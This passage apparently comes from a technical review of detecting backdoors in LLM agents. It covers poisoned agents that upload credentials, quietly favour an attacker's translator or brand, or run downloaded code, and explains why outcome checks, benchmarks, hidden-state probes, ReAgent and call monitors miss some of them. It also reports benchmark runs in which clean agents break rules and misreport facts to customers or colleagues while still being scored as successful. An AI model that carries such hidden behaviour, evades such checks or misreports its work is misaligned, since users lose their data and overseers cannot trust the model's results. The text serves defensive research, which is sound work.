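$$\sum_x \phi(x)\,[Q(x)-P(x)] \;\le\; \sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)} [Q(x)-P(x)] \;=\; d(P,Q) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because $\phi(x)$ is at most 1 and results that are more common with the clean agent can only lower the sum. The next step holds because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the total amount by which $Q$ exceeds $P$ equals the total amount by which $P$ exceeds $Q$, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences.

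So the test detects the poisoned agent at most $\varepsilon$ more often than it falsely flags the clean one. Suppose the clean agent produces an acceptable translation 92% of the time and the poisoned agent 90% of the time, and the tester learns only whether each translation passed. The distance is 0.02. A tester who flags an agent whenever its translation fails will flag the poisoned agent 10% of the time and the clean agent 8% of the time. No other rule based on a single pass or fail result can produce a gap of more than 2 percentage points, even if the tester knows the trigger and both pass rates.

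Yang and colleagues define Thought-Attack as an attack that does not change the distribution of the final output. So $\varepsilon$ is zero, and every outcome check flags the clean and poisoned agents equally often.

A poisoned agent can differ from a clean one much more in its steps than in its results. If a clean agent picks each of three translators a third of the time and the poisoned agent picks the attacker's translator 98% of the time, the total variation distance between their choices is about 0.65. A tester can therefore learn far more from one log entry than from one grade.

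The same quantity covers both ways of missing a backdoor. If a share $s$ of the test tasks contains the trigger, then

$$d(P,Q) = s\,d_{\text{trigger}} + (1-s)\,d_{\text{no trigger}},$$

where the two distances on the right compare the agents on tasks with and without the trigger. For the file-deleting backdoor, $d_{\text{trigger}}$ is close to 1 but $s$ is zero. For the translation backdoor, $s$ can be 1 but $d_{\text{trigger}}$ is close to zero.

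### Repeating the test

Over $n$ independent tasks, the probability of detecting the poisoned agent exceeds the probability of falsely accusing the clean agent by at most $n\varepsilon$. Replacing the clean agent's $n$ results with the poisoned agent's, one at a time, changes the probability of an alarm by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and therefore by at most $n\varepsilon$ in total.

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the gap is at most 20 percentage points for ten tasks. At 50 tasks the limit reaches 100 points and no longer rules out any gap, but this doesn't mean that 50 tasks are enough.

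The number of tasks a tester needs depends on how the results differ. Suppose 2% of the poisoned agent's translations include an advertisement that a clean agent would never write. The tester has a 64% chance of seeing at least one in 50 tasks and a 95% chance in 150. But if the only difference is a failure rate of 10% instead of 8%, even a tester who knows the clean agent's true failure rate needs about 1,500 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, checking results can't reveal the backdoor, however many tasks the tester runs.

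If a backdoored agent carries memories from one task to the next, its results could drift further from a clean agent's over time, so testers should include some long sequences of tasks as well as separate ones.

### Equal pass rates can hide different results

The limit depends on how much of the result the tester looks at. A pass rate groups thousands of possible translations into passes and failures, so two agents can have the same pass rate and still produce very different translations.

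A tester who collected enough samples might learn to recognise each translation service's French, which weakens the premise of Thought-Attack. If the wording always revealed the service, the distance between the agents' texts would be 0.65, the same as the distance between their tool choices.

A graded score also shows differences that don't appear in a pass rate. In the sneaker experiments, some poisoned agents passed more often than clean ones but earned lower rewards.

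A tester can also compare the whole state of the environment before and after the task. One hidden action that Syros and colleagues tested changes a settings file on the user's machine. Tests of a bug fix wouldn't normally check that file, but a comparison of the whole disk would show the change. An upload of credentials might not change the disk, so the tester would also have to record network traffic, and by then the outcome check is quite close to a check of the agent's steps.

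Comparing states also requires knowing which changes are legitimate. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports a case where the benchmark τ-bench got this wrong. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, with a language model playing the customer. It grades the agent largely by comparing the final database with the expected one.

In one simulated conversation, a customer asked to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules didn't allow her to cancel. The agent refused and offered her a new booking, which the rules did allow. She accepted in the message that ended the conversation, so the agent had no chance to book the flight. The agent got full marks because the database hadn't changed. If it had made the booking, it would have scored zero.

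The database check also passed an agent that gave a colleague false information. A customer claimed to be a gold member. The agent looked up her record, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a gold member. The database was unchanged, so the agent got full marks, although the note could have led the colleague to give her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

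### Standard benchmarks and the hidden upload

Pallakonda and colleagues tested whether ordinary benchmarks could reveal the credential-uploading backdoor in *SilentCall*. They used 18 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, language, tool use and safety. A model judge scored 13 of them, because fine-tuned models often gave a correct answer in the wrong format. Programs scored the other five. The table gives average scores:

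| Model | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.1 | 55.5 |
| Clean comparison | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Poisoned | 45.5 | 55.4 |
| Poisoned, then reinforcement learning (two versions) | 45.6 and 46.2 | 56.1 and 55.6 |

Every poisoned model scored within 1.3 points of the clean comparison model of the same size. The smaller models scored about 6 to 7 points below the original, but the clean model dropped the most. A tester who compared a suspect model only with the original could easily mistake the effects of ordinary fine-tuning for signs of poisoning.

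The researchers looked separately at the four benchmarks most closely related to alignment, in case the poison had made the models generally less honest or safe:

| Benchmark | What it tests | 4B clean | 4B poisoned | 8B clean | 8B poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | 52.0 | 48.5 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers | 76.6 | 75.0 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
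| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 79.7 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.7 | 25.5 | 35.4 | 33.0 |

The differences have no consistent pattern. The poisoned models did better than the clean ones on XSTest, and the largest gap, on BBQ, appeared only in the 8B models. The two versions with reinforcement learning had a similar gap on BBQ, but this adds little evidence because both came from the same poisoned model.

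Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the attack leaves no trace on standard benchmarks. This is true of the averages, but some individual scores differed a lot. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test with about 10,000 questions, the clean 4B model scored 67.3 and the poisoned one 56.6. That gap is too large to come from the choice of questions. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the clean model scored 11.1 and the poisoned one 30.0, so a tester who took the lower score as a sign of poisoning would have picked the clean model.

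A tester can therefore use the benchmarks to distinguish these two models, but not to identify which one has the backdoor. The researchers trained only one clean model of each size, and the poisoned models had twice as many training examples. Testing several clean models, some trained on as many examples as the poisoned ones, would show how much scores normally vary.

The researchers attribute the result to the missing trigger, since benchmarks measure ordinary behaviour and the backdoor changes behaviour only in the chosen year. Running the same benchmarks with that year in the system message would test this explanation. Scores might barely change even with the trigger present, because most of the benchmarks grade only the answer. GTA would be more likely to detect the upload because it compares the agent's tool calls with a reference trajectory.

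### Correct results hide bad steps in clean agents too

An agent doesn't need a backdoor to reach the right result in the wrong way. Cao and colleagues measured how often this happens with a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It counts a run as a success only if the benchmark passes it and a judge finds no violation of six requirements. For each run, the "gated utility" $U'$ is

$$U' = U \times \prod_{k=1}^{6} I_k.$$

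$U$ is 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success and 0 otherwise. Each of the other factors is also 1 or 0:

| Factor | Equals 1 if the agent |
|---|---|
| $I_1$, policy compliance | acts within the company's rules |
| $I_2$, policy faithfulness | describes those rules correctly |
| $I_3$, execution consistency | does what it claims to have done |
| $I_4$, data faithfulness | reports data from its tools correctly |
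| $I_5$, intent adherence | respects the user's stated wishes |
| $I_6$, question fulfilment | answers the user's questions |

The formula multiplies the factors, so one violation reduces the score to zero. An agent that breaks a minor rule gets the same score as one that invents a refund, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, running each task four times:

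| Model | Setting | Success rate | Success rate after gating | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Depending on the model and setting, 27 to 78% of successes contained at least one violation. The extra checks also changed the ranking, as Mistral completed more of the shop's tasks than Kimi but fewer without a violation. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop's tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% on all four without a violation.

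These figures don't measure the share of successes with a hidden bad step, because many of the violations were false statements to the customer that anyone reading the conversation could have checked. In one run, the agent changed a booking correctly but told the passenger that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. A check that covered the agent's messages as well as the database could catch this without examining any tool calls.

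Policy-compliance violations, where the agent took or offered an action that the rules didn't allow, are a better comparison with intermediate-step backdoors. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the benchmark had passed and the judge had flagged, and counted 50 (38%) with such a violation.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, found a similar gap with a tool called AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check each trajectory against them. They applied it to 424 trajectories that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of the 58 Claude trajectories with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one rule violation.

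Many of these violations were harmless. The agent's instructions told it not to write to the user and call a tool in the same message, but Claude often did both, which accounted for 449 of the 723 violations counted in its trajectories. In 11 cases, an agent did a sum itself instead of calling the required calculator, which matters only if it gets the sum wrong.

Other violations were more serious. In seven cases, o4-mini changed a customer's account without first checking who the customer was. GPT-4.1 and Claude never did this in the sample, although the three models had similar success rates. A company that chose between them by success rate alone would have missed the difference.

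Sharma and colleagues also tested whether broken rules could predict failed tasks. A low score for following the rules on output flagged 48% of the failed runs. A randomly chosen failed run scored worse than a randomly chosen successful one about 68% of the time. Broken rules and failed tasks are related, but each often occurs without the other.

### How far to trust the model judges

Both studies depend on language models to find the violations. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5, so it judged its own runs as well as other models'. GPT-5's low violation rate could partly reflect leniency toward its own style of reasoning.

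The researchers checked the judge's flags for unnecessary or forbidden actions by comparing the agent's calls with the benchmark's expected ones, which confirmed about 90% of the flags. Humans confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen judgements about other errors. They also read all 131 airline cases and confirmed 124.

This is good evidence that most flags were correct, but it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. To estimate that, humans would have to read a random sample of the runs the judge approved, including some from each model.

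AgentPex uses GPT-5 mini as its judge, and humans checked far fewer results than the model did. Annotators found no false alarms among 13 reported violations of the output rules, but with a sample this small, the true rate of false alarms could still be around 20%. The judge also ran only once on each trajectory, so some results might change on a second run.

### Ordinary violations make malice harder to find

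If clean agents often break rules, a broken rule is weak evidence of a backdoor. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has a backdoor, and every successful run by a backdoored agent contains a violation. The table gives the probability that an agent has a backdoor after a tester finds a violation in one successful run:

| Clean successes that also contain a violation | Probability of a backdoor after one flagged run |
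|---|---|
| 83% | 0.12% |
| 27% | 0.37% |
| 1% | 9% |

At the rate Sharma and colleagues found for Claude, a violation barely changes the 0.1% starting probability that the agent has a backdoor. Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because a clean agent with a bad habit will show the same habit in run after run.

Sharma and colleagues warn that developers who receive an alert for every small violation will stop paying attention to the alerts. This would help an attacker, because a harmful call could go unnoticed among many trivial violations. The problem may shrink as models improve, because an unusual step is easier to notice when a model makes fewer ordinary mistakes. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5 had far fewer violations than the other two models.

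Some backdoors also don't make the agent break any written rule. If the instructions allow the agent to use any of three translation tools, an agent that always picks the attacker's tool is still following its instructions.

### Selecting training data by success

Developers who keep only successful trajectories are using an outcome check on their training data. It has the same weakness. Let $s$ be the share of poisoned trajectories before filtering, $a$ the share of these that pass and $b$ the share of clean trajectories that pass. After filtering, the poisoned share is

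$$s' = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}.$$

If poisoned and clean trajectories pass equally often, filtering by outcome leaves the poisoned share unchanged. But an attacker can check trajectories in advance and submit only successful ones. If 2% of the trajectories are poisoned and all of these pass, while only half of the clean ones do, the filter raises the poisoned share to 3.9%.

Syros and colleagues built their training data from about 2,400 coding tasks that an agent had already solved correctly. A filter that tested the finished code should therefore accept the records that contain a malicious call alongside the normal ones. This is an inference from how they made the records, since they didn't run their poisoned data through a developer's filter.

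### Rewarding only success

Reinforcement learning on results has a similar blind spot. Group relative policy optimisation, which reinforces attempts that score above their group's average, gives each attempt the value

$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{r_g - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward for attempt $g$, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. A negative value makes the attempt's steps less likely.

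Suppose an agent makes a hidden call in four of eight attempts, and three attempts succeed in each half. Training assigns each success a value of about 0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The values add up to zero in each half, so training neither encourages nor discourages the call overall. In a real group, one half will do better by chance, but these differences should average out if the call doesn't affect success.

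A reliable backdoor gives the training method even less to compare. If the agent uses the attacker's translator 98% of the time, all eight attempts will use it in about 85% of groups. The training method can't reinforce an alternative in those groups because the agent never tried one.

Training on task success can still influence a corrupted step if that step affects the result. A hidden call that slows the agent down and makes it run out of time would lower the average reward, so training would discourage it. But if an attacker's translator were slightly more reliable than the others, training would increase its use, which would benefit the attacker.

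The backdoor survived reinforcement learning in both the 4B and 9B coding agents that Syros and colleagues trained. The 9B model's attack success in unfamiliar repositories was 84.1% before this training, 82.2% after 12 steps and 83.8% after 22. The researchers had removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that penalty can't explain why the backdoor survived.

This experiment provides limited evidence about rewards because the training used only 100 to 200 different tasks and very few steps, whereas a large developer might train for much longer. If the trigger never appeared in those tasks, the agent rarely made the malicious call during training, so the rewards had little chance to change that behavior. In that case, the experiment shows that a backdoor can survive training in which it stays inactive, but not what happens when it fires during training and the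 reward doesn't depend on it.

### A backdoor planted before the agent exists

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) put much more clean training between the poison and the finished agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents through three stages of clean training, in which the models first imitated good examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse responses, and finally practised tasks with a reward for correct results.

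The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. In the most successful version, the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, so an employee could set off the backdoor with an ordinary request. The poisoned documents imitated changelogs, forum answers and similar technical texts, and described the malicious command as a normal response to such paths. These documents worked better than fake conversations in which an assistant carried out the command.

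For the 4B model, the attack success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before this training, the rate was low because the model hadn't yet learned the format of agent requests. Clean training made the backdoor usable by teaching the model to act as an agent.

After the last stage, the poisoned models looked normal in tests without the trigger. The poisoned 4B models chose the right command name for 67.2% of requests and the exact command for 11.5%, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model. The poisoned models never produced the malicious command in this test.

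Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful on a request if at least one of 32 attempts contains the malicious command. Even if each attempt had only an 8% chance of containing it, the attack success rate would be about 93%. The rate would also change little if clean training halved the chance per attempt from 20% to 10%, falling only from 99.9% to 96.6%. Single-attempt rates, which the researchers report separately, are a better guide to whether training weakened the backdoor.

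With a rare string as the trigger, attack success was much lower, at 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% after the three stages. With the file-path trigger, success rose sharply with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The researchers suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. If so, the risk could be greater for commercial models, but three small models are a weak basis for predicting the behaviour of much larger ones.

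The study measures whether the agent writes the malicious command, not whether it completes the user's task. It shows that a harmful action can survive clean training, but not that the result would look correct when the backdoor is triggered. An agent that almost never writes the command without the trigger will also almost never write it during clean training, so that training has little to correct.

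The translation backdoor would allow a more direct test of outcome-based rewards. Researchers could train a poisoned agent on translation requests with all three tools available, reward only the quality of the French, and track how often the agent chose the attacker's tool during training. If the three tools are equally good, the argument from averages implies that this rate would not steadily decline.

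## What checks of the individual steps can and cannot detect

A step check looks at how the agent reached its answer, so it can catch a backdoor that leaves the answer correct. Researchers have tested checks that read the model's internal activity, its written thoughts, its tool calls or its weights. Most of these tests used added or destructive actions, and none used the translation backdoor. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes dedicated defences against agent backdoors as comparatively scarce.

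### Anomalies in the model's hidden states

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A poisoned thought might produce unusual hidden states even if the text looks ordinary. Yang and colleagues looked for such anomalies in their shopping agents with DAN, a method designed for text classifiers. Its score is based on the Mahalanobis distance between a hidden state $h$ and the clean examples:

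$$s(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average clean state and $\Sigma$ describes how clean states vary. A deviation counts more in a direction where clean states vary little.

The researchers tested agents trained on 50 poisoned examples. In one setting the tester didn't know at which step the trigger appeared. In the other the tester did know, which the researchers call impractical. The ranges cover two ways of summarising a thought, by its last token or by the average of all its tokens:

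| Trigger | Step known? | AUROC | Poisoned samples accepted as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the request | No | 74.35–74.38% | 95–96% |
| In the request | Yes | 81.32–82.21% | 82.57–90.83% |
| In the search results | No | 61.64–65.35% | 100% |
| In the search results | Yes | 67.92–69.06% | 100% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random poisoned sample gets a higher anomaly score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. For the last column, the researchers set the alarm threshold so that 5% of clean validation samples exceeded it, then counted the poisoned samples that scored below it.

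When the tester didn't know the step, DAN did no better than flagging 5% of samples at random, which would miss 95% of the poisoned ones. Poisoned samples tended to score somewhat higher than clean ones, but they rarely stood out from the most unusual clean samples.

Yang and colleagues think the method fails because the attacker's content is a short phrase inside a long thought. They didn't run DAN on Thought-Attack, but they expect that attack to be even harder to detect. This seems likely, since the name of a translation tool is also a short phrase.

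*BackdoorAgent* reports a similar problem with the probabilities that models assign to their output tokens. Tokens belonging to the attacker's behaviour had higher probabilities than other tokens, but the difference was small and inconsistent across tasks. That study planted its attacks in the agent's planning, memory and tools, so the result may not apply to backdoors trained into the model's weights.

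Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to recognise wrong tool calls. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) examines whether a probe trained on ordinary mistakes still works when someone attacks the agent through its tools' replies. Even a perfect probe of this kind could miss the translation backdoor, because calling the attacker's translator is a correct way to translate a letter.

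Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, a method that finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights, then flags tasks whose hidden states align unusually strongly with those directions. It caught every attack by their data-leaking agents, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so on web tasks it could not distinguish attacks from harmless behavior.

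The researchers attribute the false alarms to the examples used to define normal behaviour. In the customer-service test, these were mostly general tool-use conversations, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. Examples closer to the agent's actual tasks might reduce the false alarms, but a user who downloads a model may not have any.

### Comparing thoughts, actions and the request

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, propose a check called ReAgent that needs only the text of the agent's steps. It makes two comparisons:

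1. After each step, the agent's own model judges whether the action matches the thought.
2. At the end of the task, the model reads the thoughts, guesses what the user asked for, and compares this guess with the real request.

An attack that poisons only the agent's actions may fail the first comparison. If it also poisons the thoughts to match, it is more likely to fail the second.

The researchers tested ReAgent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B agents, with poison in half of the training data. Two of the backdoors added a destructive command to file or database work, and the third bought Adidas when the user asked for sneakers. The table gives the range across the three models:

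| Task | Attacks missed, thoughts and actions poisoned | Attacks missed, only actions poisoned | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 24–30% | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Databases | 4–10% | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | 12–37% | 10–48% | 12–24% |

Li and colleagues call the share of missed attacks the attack success rate. ReAgent did much better than the alternatives they tried. One alternative had the agent rephrase the shopping request first, but 84 to 98% of the attacks still succeeded, because rephrasing a request for sneakers doesn't change which product is requested.

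ReAgent catches many shopping attacks because the brand name appears in the agent's thoughts. In the published example, the agent wrote that it would look for Adidas, so the reconstructed request also mentioned Adidas and the second comparison flagged the word. But the user had asked for Stan Smith sneakers, an Adidas model, so a clean agent would probably have bought the same brand.

The false alarms often come from small differences in wording. In one case, the model flagged a mismatch because the user set a limit of $40 and the reconstruction had "within my price range" instead. If 10 of 1,000 shopping tasks triggered the backdoor, ReAgent would catch about 9 of them and raise about 168 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms would be real. This estimate uses the rates for the GPT-3.5 agent with poisoned thoughts.

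ReAgent also relies on the suspect model to check itself. Li and colleagues assume that a backdoored agent can still analyse and explain its behaviour, since users wouldn't adopt it otherwise. An attacker who knew about the check could train the model to approve the malicious step. Having a separate, trusted model make both comparisons would avoid this.

### Why the attacker's translator can pass both comparisons

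Suppose a user asks for a French translation of a letter. The backdoored agent writes the thought "I should use the second translator" and calls that translator, which gives the attacker the letter. The action matches the thought, so the first comparison passes. At the end, the model reconstructs the user's likely request from the thoughts as translating a letter into French. This matches the actual request, so the second comparison also passes.

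This is an inference, since Li and colleagues didn't test ReAgent on Thought-Attack, but their account of its limitations supports it. They say ReAgent struggles when the malicious action fits the user's request and is suspicious only in comparison with a clean agent's behavior. Their example is an agent that always picks Adidas for a user who asked for sneakers of any brand.

ReAgent might flag the translator's name as something the user never asked for, as it did with Adidas. But clean agents also have to name a translator, so this rule would produce false alarms on them.

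An added call is easier to catch this way. If a coding agent plans to fix a bug and its action also uploads a password, the action doesn't match the thought. If the thought also mentions the upload, the reconstructed request should include an upload that the user never asked for. The closest evidence for this case comes from the file and database results, where ReAgent still missed between 2% and 47% of attacks.

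### Judging each call against the request

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. It needs no access to the model's weights or reasoning. A small classifier labels the call safe, warning or critical based on the tool's name and arguments. If the label is critical, a language model uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request warrants the call. A call is warranted if it serves the request directly or is a proportionate step towards it.

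They tested the monitor on 10,007 calls from the conversations they had used to train the poisoned models in *SilentCall*. Of these, 3,181 were the credential upload and the rest were legitimate:

| Monitor | Uploads caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
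| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The classifier misclassified some harmless diagnostic commands as attacks. It also flagged operations that are risky but often legitimate, such as changing permissions on a shared disk. The judge cleared most of these because it had access to the user's request.

The 100% detection rate covers one payload. The classifier's input doesn't include the conversation, so its 3,181 test inputs were almost identical. This upload command wasn't in its training data, but credential theft was labelled critical there. The result is stronger evidence about the judge, which had to recognise the same upload in thousands of different conversations.

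The smallest judge missed two uploads. In both cases the user was already asking about cloud-storage credentials, so the attacker's command looked relevant. This suggests that an attacker could hide a call more easily by making it resemble the task.

The false alarms could still be a nuisance. At a rate of 1.73% per call, about 30% of tasks with 20 legitimate calls would contain at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent. The delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use than in the test, where almost a third of the calls were attacks, all of which went to the judge. With only legitimate calls, the average delay would be about 200 milliseconds.

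General-purpose guardrail models did much worse in tests by Boisvert and colleagues, who used four of them to screen training data for malicious actions. None caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. The one that caught the most also flagged 51.8% of the clean customer-service examples, because these contain addresses and credit-card details.

Neither of the two guardrails run while the agents worked reduced the attack's 100% success rate on customer-service tasks. On web tasks, one lowered the success rate from about 92% to 85%, and the other had no clear effect.

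The payload may explain part of this difference. Uploading stored credentials to an outside address is suspicious in almost any conversation, whereas one of the leaks that Boisvert and colleagues tested went through what looked like a compliance-logging tool. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that existing filters failed to stop the leak that Zhang and Pei disguised as a search, but they have not yet tested their own monitor on disguised calls like these.

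A monitor of this kind would probably miss the attacker's translator. The classifier is unlikely to mark a translation call as critical, and a judge would find that the call serves the request. A stricter judge could flag that the letter is being sent to an outside service, but the other translators are outside services too. A judge would have a better chance of catching the shopping agent that adds "Adidas" to its first search, but probably not the one that searches normally and then picks an Adidas pair.

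### Making the hidden call slip out

Someone who has the model's weights can look for a hidden call before using the agent. Pallakonda and colleagues gave their models ordinary requests without the trigger and raised the sampling temperature $T$. A model with score $z_i$ for option $i$ chooses it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A higher temperature makes unlikely outputs more likely. The poisoned models had learned the upload, so they occasionally produced it without the trigger. The clean comparison models were never trained on it and did not produce it in any of 12,000 trials.

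The researchers flag a model if more than 0.5% of 3,000 untriggered responses, sampled at a temperature of 2.0, contain the upload. This test caught all six poisoned models, including the one with the fewest uploads, 62.

They recognised the upload by searching for a known part of the command, which a real tester wouldn't know. They suggest using their classifier instead but haven't tested this. The classifier probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because it flagged 16% of legitimate calls and the hidden call appeared in only 2 to 4% of responses. A person could review the flagged calls and look for one that keeps recurring without a reason.

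Clean agents also call the attacker's translator sometimes, so a call to it does not show that an agent has the backdoor. Raising the temperature would make a biased tool choice harder to detect, because it pushes the choices closer to an even split. Blankenstein and colleagues found that a higher temperature modestly reduced tool bias in ordinary models. The tester can use normal settings, since ordinary translation requests already trigger this backdoor.

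### Comparing the weights with a clean model

Pallakonda and colleagues also compared each fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original model. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x |F(x)-G(x)|.$$

$F(x)$ and $G(x)$ are the shares of weights at or below $x$ in the two models. The researchers computed $D$ separately for different parts of the network and kept the largest value:

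| Model | Clean comparison | Poisoned | Ratio | Ratio after equal numbers of training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| 8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The poisoned models had moved further from the original, partly because they trained for longer, on twice as many examples. The last column only partly corrects for this. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, fell during training, and the poisoned models were only halfway through their schedule at that point, so they had probably made larger updates on average.

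The researchers suggest treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious, but the 8B model falls below that threshold when the number of steps is equal. Comparing hidden states separated the 8B models fairly well but the 4B models only barely. With one clean model of each size, nobody can yet say how much these measures vary by chance.

The method also requires the original model, the suspect model's training recipe and suitable clean data. A company that hosts models might have these, but most users won't, and a dishonest publisher can misreport the recipe.

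A larger change in the weights may not come from poisoned training data. Learning to write a harmless log entry in a particular year might change the weights just as much. Training a model to do this would show whether the method detects malicious behaviour or any extra conditional behaviour. A translation backdoor made by replacing some ordinary records with others adds no extra examples, so it could leave a much smaller difference for the method to find.

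### Single calls and patterns of choice

A monitor can block an unrequested upload of credentials without deciding whether the model has a backdoor, because the upload is wrong whoever trained the agent. But if a backdoor makes the agent favor one of three suitable translation tools, no single call to that tool is wrong, so a tester has to combine evidence from many tasks to detect the preference.

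Bayes' rule shows the difference. Let $P(x_i)$ and $Q(x_i)$ be the probabilities that a clean and a poisoned agent make the choice $x_i$ in task $i$. If the tasks are independent,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{poisoned}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\Pr(\text{clean}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{poisoned})}{\Pr(\text{clean})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q(x_i)}{P(x_i)}.$$

In *SilentCall*, a poisoned model made the upload in about 99.6% of triggered tasks, and a clean model made none in 1,000. The clean model's true rate is therefore probably below 0.3%, so a single upload in such a task multiplies the odds that the model is poisoned by more than 300.

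Suppose a poisoned agent uses the attacker's translator 98% of the time and a clean agent uses it a third of the time. One call to that translator multiplies the odds that the agent is poisoned by only about 3, and five in a row multiply them by about 220. If a clean agent would use the translator 80% of the time, the tester needs about 27 calls in a row for the same effect.

The earlier sample-size calculation showed that the number of tasks needed is manageable. A reliable baseline is harder to get because ordinary models also choose some tools more often than others.

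Other models may give a rough baseline when the tester can't train a clean version of the suspect model. Blankenstein and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the largest Qwen3 model mostly favoured the same tools, while GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA had noticeably different preferences. A suspect model whose preferences differ from the majority's deserves a closer look, but a fine-tuned model such as ToolLLaMA can differ without anyone having planted a preference.

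### Approved tools and usage counts

An approved-tool list blocks the attacker's translator if the company has never approved it, even if nobody has detected the backdoor. The list doesn't help if the translator is a popular service that the company has already approved, and it can't stop a shopping agent from favouring one brand inside an approved shop.

A list of tool names would also have missed the upload in *SilentCall*, because the agent used the same command-line tool for the upload as for legitimate work. The company would have to restrict where the tool can send data as well. Boisvert and colleagues note that an attacker facing such restrictions could instead train the agent to email the data through an approved service, delete files, or change permissions.

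Usage counts can reveal a preference among approved tools. A company could record which translator handles each request and compare each translator's share before and after switching to a new model, using similar requests and the same tool list. A jump from 40% to 98% for one translator would justify an investigation. For the shopping agent, the company would count brands instead.

The company can also take the choice of tool away from the agent. Blankenstein and colleagues propose selecting the tools that suit a request and then picking one of them at random. They report that this greatly reduces bias while keeping most tasks solvable. They designed the method for ordinary bias, but it should also weaken a planted preference if a trusted program selects the suitable tools. A suspect model could exclude the competing translators at that step.

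Choosing a translator at random protects competing vendors better than it protects privacy. With three translators, the attacker's service receives a third of the letters on average, and a user who translates five letters has an 87% chance of sending at least one to the attacker.
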